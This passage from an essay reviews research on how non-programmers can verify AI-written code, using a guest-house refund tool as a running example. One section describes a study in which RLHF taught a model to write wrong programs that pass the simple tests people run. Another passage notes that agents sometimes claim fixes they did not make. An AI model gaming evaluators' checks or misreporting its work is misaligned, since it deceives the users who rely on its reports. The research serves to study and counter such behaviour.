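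Confidence was also a poor indicator of success in the other tasks. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had really performed. They had repaired 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round, and they repaired 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. About the same share did some extra checking in both rounds, but more of them recognized the defect in the second. Participants' confidence hardly changed. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement in repairs, but learning that a program had passed its checks and was still wrong may also have taught people more than a general warning did.

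### From a warning to a repair

Participants got no warning of these defects, but they readily identified the problem when a check failed and a comment explained why. A reviewer's written comments are easier to ignore, especially if they appear below a verdict that accepts the code. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) reports that students with an AI code reviewer acted on 32% of its suggestions in one year and 33% in the next. The paper interprets this as selective trust, but the action rate alone can't show whether the students were right to ignore the rest.

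The owner can easily check a warning that a guest who cancels exactly 7 days ahead gets half their money back. She may not understand "The condition excludes the boundary value," which describes the same defect. She can ask the critic what to do in the tool and what she would see if the comment were right. If the critic can't name a visible symptom, the comment may still be true, because many security flaws have none. She then has to pay someone to judge the comment or let an agent make the change, and agents sometimes damage correct code when they respond to a false alarm.

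People can also make mistakes when they ask for a repair. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study in which one user, who was not a professional programmer, asked the AI for repairs by pasting in 31 error messages in a row. An error message shows that something broke but not what the user wanted. The owner could instead write that a guest who paid 200 and cancels exactly 7 days ahead must get 200 back, and that refunds for other days must stay as they are. This gives the agent less reason to conclude that the test is wrong.

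To confirm the repair, she should cancel bookings 8, 7 and 6 days ahead herself. An agent may say it has fixed a problem when it has not, as the primary-school teacher discovered when her application kept accepting impossible birth dates.

### Judging whether a test is right

A failed test can be a false warning, because its expected answer may be wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied how well people judge such answers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The participants were 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, which they could assume were correct, and one assertion about each function, written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

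The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function was supposed to return the items that two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the incorrect assertion gave the expected result as [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

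These programmers caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected about 26% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 25% of a model's assertions were wrong, about 19% of the ones a programmer approved would still be wrong.

Most of the assertions came with an explanation in ordinary words. Some explanations were accurate, while others were too strict, too loose or wrong. Overall, explanations didn't make people's judgments more accurate, and even the accurate ones gave no significant benefit over having none. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to worse judgments than accurate ones did, and they made people more confident than having no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). For example, "Checks that early cancellations receive a full refund" leaves out the cutoff for "early", so the owner could understand every word and still not know what the test expects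 on day 7.

The study does not prove that people without programming skills would do even worse. Participants' experience and skill in Python did not predict their accuracy, but they could all read the assertions, so the pattern may not extend to people who can't. No participant had to judge an assertion from its explanation alone, as the owner would. She would also be judging her own rule, while the participants relied on someone else's description of what the function should do.

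Some evidence supports using concrete cases instead. Kaufman and colleagues listened to ten more programmers reason aloud. In 18 of the 29 responses in which a programmer judged an assertion to be wrong, the programmer had worked through a counterexample, usually to confirm a suspicion.

### When a clean report replaces checking

Unlike a warning, which the owner can look into, a clean report gives her a reason to stop looking for problems. One participant in Dissanayake's study assumed that the code was correct because it had passed the tests and the required checks, despite the researchers' caution about those checks.

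Experienced developers take the same shortcut. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, because reading test results is much faster than reading code. They also trusted agents more in areas they knew little about. One, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." The owner cannot judge the code of any program. Another developer gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers, but such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the agents share errors.

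In the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider ordinary test suites a poor fit for non-technical users, who have to check the tests as well as the code if the AI wrote both. They would rather show these users previews and interactive summaries.

A check that misses many defects can leave the owner worse off if she relies on it instead of her own trials. Suppose her trials would find half of the defects in her tool, and an AI reviewer finds 30%. If she still runs her trials after a clean review, and the two miss defects independently, 35% of the defects remain (0.5 × 0.7). If she skips her trials because the review was clean, 70% remain, compared with 50% if she had used only her trials.

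Research on other kinds of judgment also finds that people follow AI advice too readily. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI's confidence was low. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but produced no significant gain on those it had answered wrongly, where human judgment was most needed. In experiments described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rating sentences with an AI assistant relied on it too much when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence. Showing them two responses with opposite verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance. The owner could similarly ask one model to argue that her tool is ready and another to argue that it isn't, though this evidence does not come from judgments about code.

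A bad experience may restore caution only briefly. Dissanayake's participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a few clean reports could be enough for people to lose the caution they gained from the wrong refund.

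### Smaller parts and confirmed examples

Some kinds of help have clearly improved people's judgment. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had to repair faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written to programming-contest problems. To help them, a model split each program into smaller pieces and described what each was for, using examples of splits that had helped or hindered people in earlier repairs.

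| Group | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, split program |
|---|---|---|
| 19 "non-experts" | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| 11 experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts with the split programs did about as well as experts without them. But these "non-experts" were students who could solve medium-level problems on LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. None of them was like the guest-house owner, who could read the descriptions but not the pieces of code.

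Splitting a program can also make an omission easier to see. In one case, two of the pieces each handled a special situation, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. Virk and Liu cite earlier work in which dividing AI-written code into helper columns made spreadsheets easier to diagnose. The refund tool could similarly show its steps on the screen: "Notice: 7 days. Rule applied: late cancellation. Refund: 100." The owner would then see which step went wrong without opening the code.

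Another approach is to ask people about examples before showing them any code. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced a system called TiCoder that does this. A model writes several versions of a program and several possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version and asks the user whether the most informative test is right. It then discards the versions that contradict the answer. It scores each test by how evenly it divides the versions:

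score = smaller of (versions that pass, versions that fail) / larger of the two

Suppose a model writes five versions of the refund tool, three with `>` and two with `>=`. All five pass a test that expects a refund of 200 for a cancellation 10 days ahead, so that test scores 0. A test that expects 200 for a cancellation 7 days ahead scores 2/3, because two versions pass it and three fail. TiCoder would therefore show the day-7 test to the owner, who might not have thought of that case. When she confirms that the refund should be 200, TiCoder discards the three faulty versions. But if all five versions used `>`, the day-7 test would also score 0, and TiCoder would not rank it above the 10-day test. The method looks for disagreements between versions, so it can easily miss an error that they all share.

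Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. In each task, the programmers had to find the one correct program among five, or say that there was none. Without TiCoder, they answered correctly 40% of the time. When they first judged two proposed examples as right or wrong, they answered correctly 84% of the time and reported much less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected results themselves, they answered correctly 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

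One example shows the risk in both methods. The program was supposed to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 confirmed it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have confirmed a 3 if the model had proposed it. After a wrong answer, TiCoder permanently throws out the correct program.

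*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of questioning to entire applications. Its system divides a website into small decisions and has the user choose or rank options for each, or answer "don't know" or "don't care". Claude Opus 4.5 then built websites from the resulting requirements. According to an AI judge, they met about 66% of what the user wanted, compared with 34% without the questions. Another model simulated most of the users, and the system doesn't check code for defects. But asking about requirements early can settle questions that no later test can, such as whether the 7 days are counted in dates or hours.

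### Programs that pass the examples people choose

Confirming a few examples works less well if a model has learned what people tend to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, tested this with ten engineering students who had experience in Python. The students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests.

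In the researchers' pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers had too few human ratings of code to train on, so they used this habit as a stand-in for human approval. They rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. After this training, its programs were correct only slightly more often, but the students accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones, up from 29.6%.

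Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the student's tests. The programs also became harder to read, which led students to rely on tests. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being careless. When the researchers rewarded the model for full correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

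The model was small, its reward was deliberately shallow, and only ten people judged its programs, so the percentages are weak evidence about current coding agents. Still, an owner who always tries 10 days and 3 days is using the kind of simple check that such a model learns to pass. She needs some less obvious cases, and a few that the coding agent has never seen.

### A table of cases before the code

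These findings suggest a procedure for the guest-house owner. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole on people like her.

1. She gives a model her refund policy in a new session, before any code exists. She asks for cases at the limit of each rule, and for cases where two sensible readings would give different refunds.
2. She writes down the right refund for each case and only then looks at the model's answers. Where they differ, one of them has made a mistake or the policy is unclear.
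3. An agent turns the approved table into tests that enter a booking and cancel it as a guest would. The agent that writes the tool may run these tests but not change them, and the owner keeps her own copy of the table.
4. The test report lists each case in ordinary words with the refund that appeared on the screen. She compares it with her copy.
5. She tries a few more cases by hand that no agent has seen, such as a guest who paid 90 and cancels 25 days ahead.
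6. After every later change to the tool, all the tests run again.

For a guest who paid 200, her table might look like this:

| Case | Refund she approves |
|---|---|
| Cancels 30 days before arrival | 200 |
| Cancels 8 days before arrival | 200 |
| Cancels exactly 7 days before arrival | 200 |
| Cancels 6 days before arrival | 100 |
| Is due on Saturday at 15:00 and cancels the Saturday before at 20:00 | 200 |
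| Cancels 10 days before arrival and presses the refund button twice | 200 in total |
| Is due in 3 days, moves the booking to next month, then cancels | 100 |

If the model proposes 100 for the third case, it has misread "at least", and she finds out before it writes any code. In the fifth case, she has to choose between dates and hours. The last case exposes a loophole: her original sentence would give a full refund to a guest who moves the booking first. She can now decide how to handle it.

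The second step is meant to combine the benefits of both versions of TiCoder. Proposed answers are easier to judge, but they can lead people to approve a mistake. The owner can easily write her own answers first, because the arithmetic is simple and the policy is hers. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise concludes that people still have to validate the expected answers in AI-written tests, and that describing the intended behavior to the model might help only slightly.

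Some evidence suggests that beginners can also work from suggested cases. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) studied 18 students who were new to testing. Ten used a general AI assistant that could write tests for them. The other eight got only hints, each giving a behavior to test, an action to take and the result to expect. The two groups' tests were of similar quality by most measures, and on one task the group with hints covered the requirements about as well with fewer tests. However, the groups were too small to rule out a real difference, and the students wrote their tests in Java, a job the owner would leave to an agent.

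### Defects the table cannot catch

The table settles what the program should do in seven situations. How it fares against different defects depends on whether one of those situations brings the defect to the screen:

| Defect | Does the table catch it? |
|---|---|
| `>` in place of `>=` | Yes, the 7-day case shows 100 |
| The tool counts hours when the owner wants dates | Yes, the Saturday case shows 100 |
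| A second click pays the guest twice | Yes, because she listed it |
| A later change breaks the refund rule | Yes, if it affects a listed case |
| The agent wrote code to fit only the listed cases | No, but a case she held back may |
| The tool keeps tourist tax that the guest should get back | No, unless she or the model knows the bylaw |
| The login page accepts a wrong password | No, but she could add that case |
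| An unguarded entry point exposes guests' data | No |

The fourth row depends on the tests staying fixed, and the others depend on somebody having thought of the case. A model that drafts the table can leave out an important case. *From What to How* (2026) examined acceptance tests written by an open model. These tests check whether software does what its users asked for. The model often wrote several tests of the same thing, and it covered the states "confirmed" and "cancelled" but consistently left out "pending". A guest house also has bookings that are waiting for payment, and the owner's table has no row for them. She may well notice the missing row if she goes through a normal week's bookings, though omissions are easy to overlook.

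Adding rows to the owner's table is not enough to check security. She can add a row for a wrong password, but an attacker can send requests that bypass her screens or find a secret access key that the agent left in the code. *Vibe Coding in Practice: Flow, Technical Debt, and Guidelines for Sustainable Use* (2025) reports an automated security scan of seven early vibe-coded applications. Unsafe handling of input, insecure file operations and exposed credentials made up more than 70% of the findings. An application with any of these flaws could still pass all seven rows of the owner's table.

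For such defects she has to rely on a critic, a security scanner or a person with the right skills. According to the same paper, Lovable offers a scan that uses language models to find security problems and can repair them automatically. She then doesn't have to understand the warning or phrase the request, but she can't tell whether the warning was true, whether the repair worked, or whether the scan missed something worse. She can at least rerun her seven cases afterwards to check that the repair hasn't broken the refunds.
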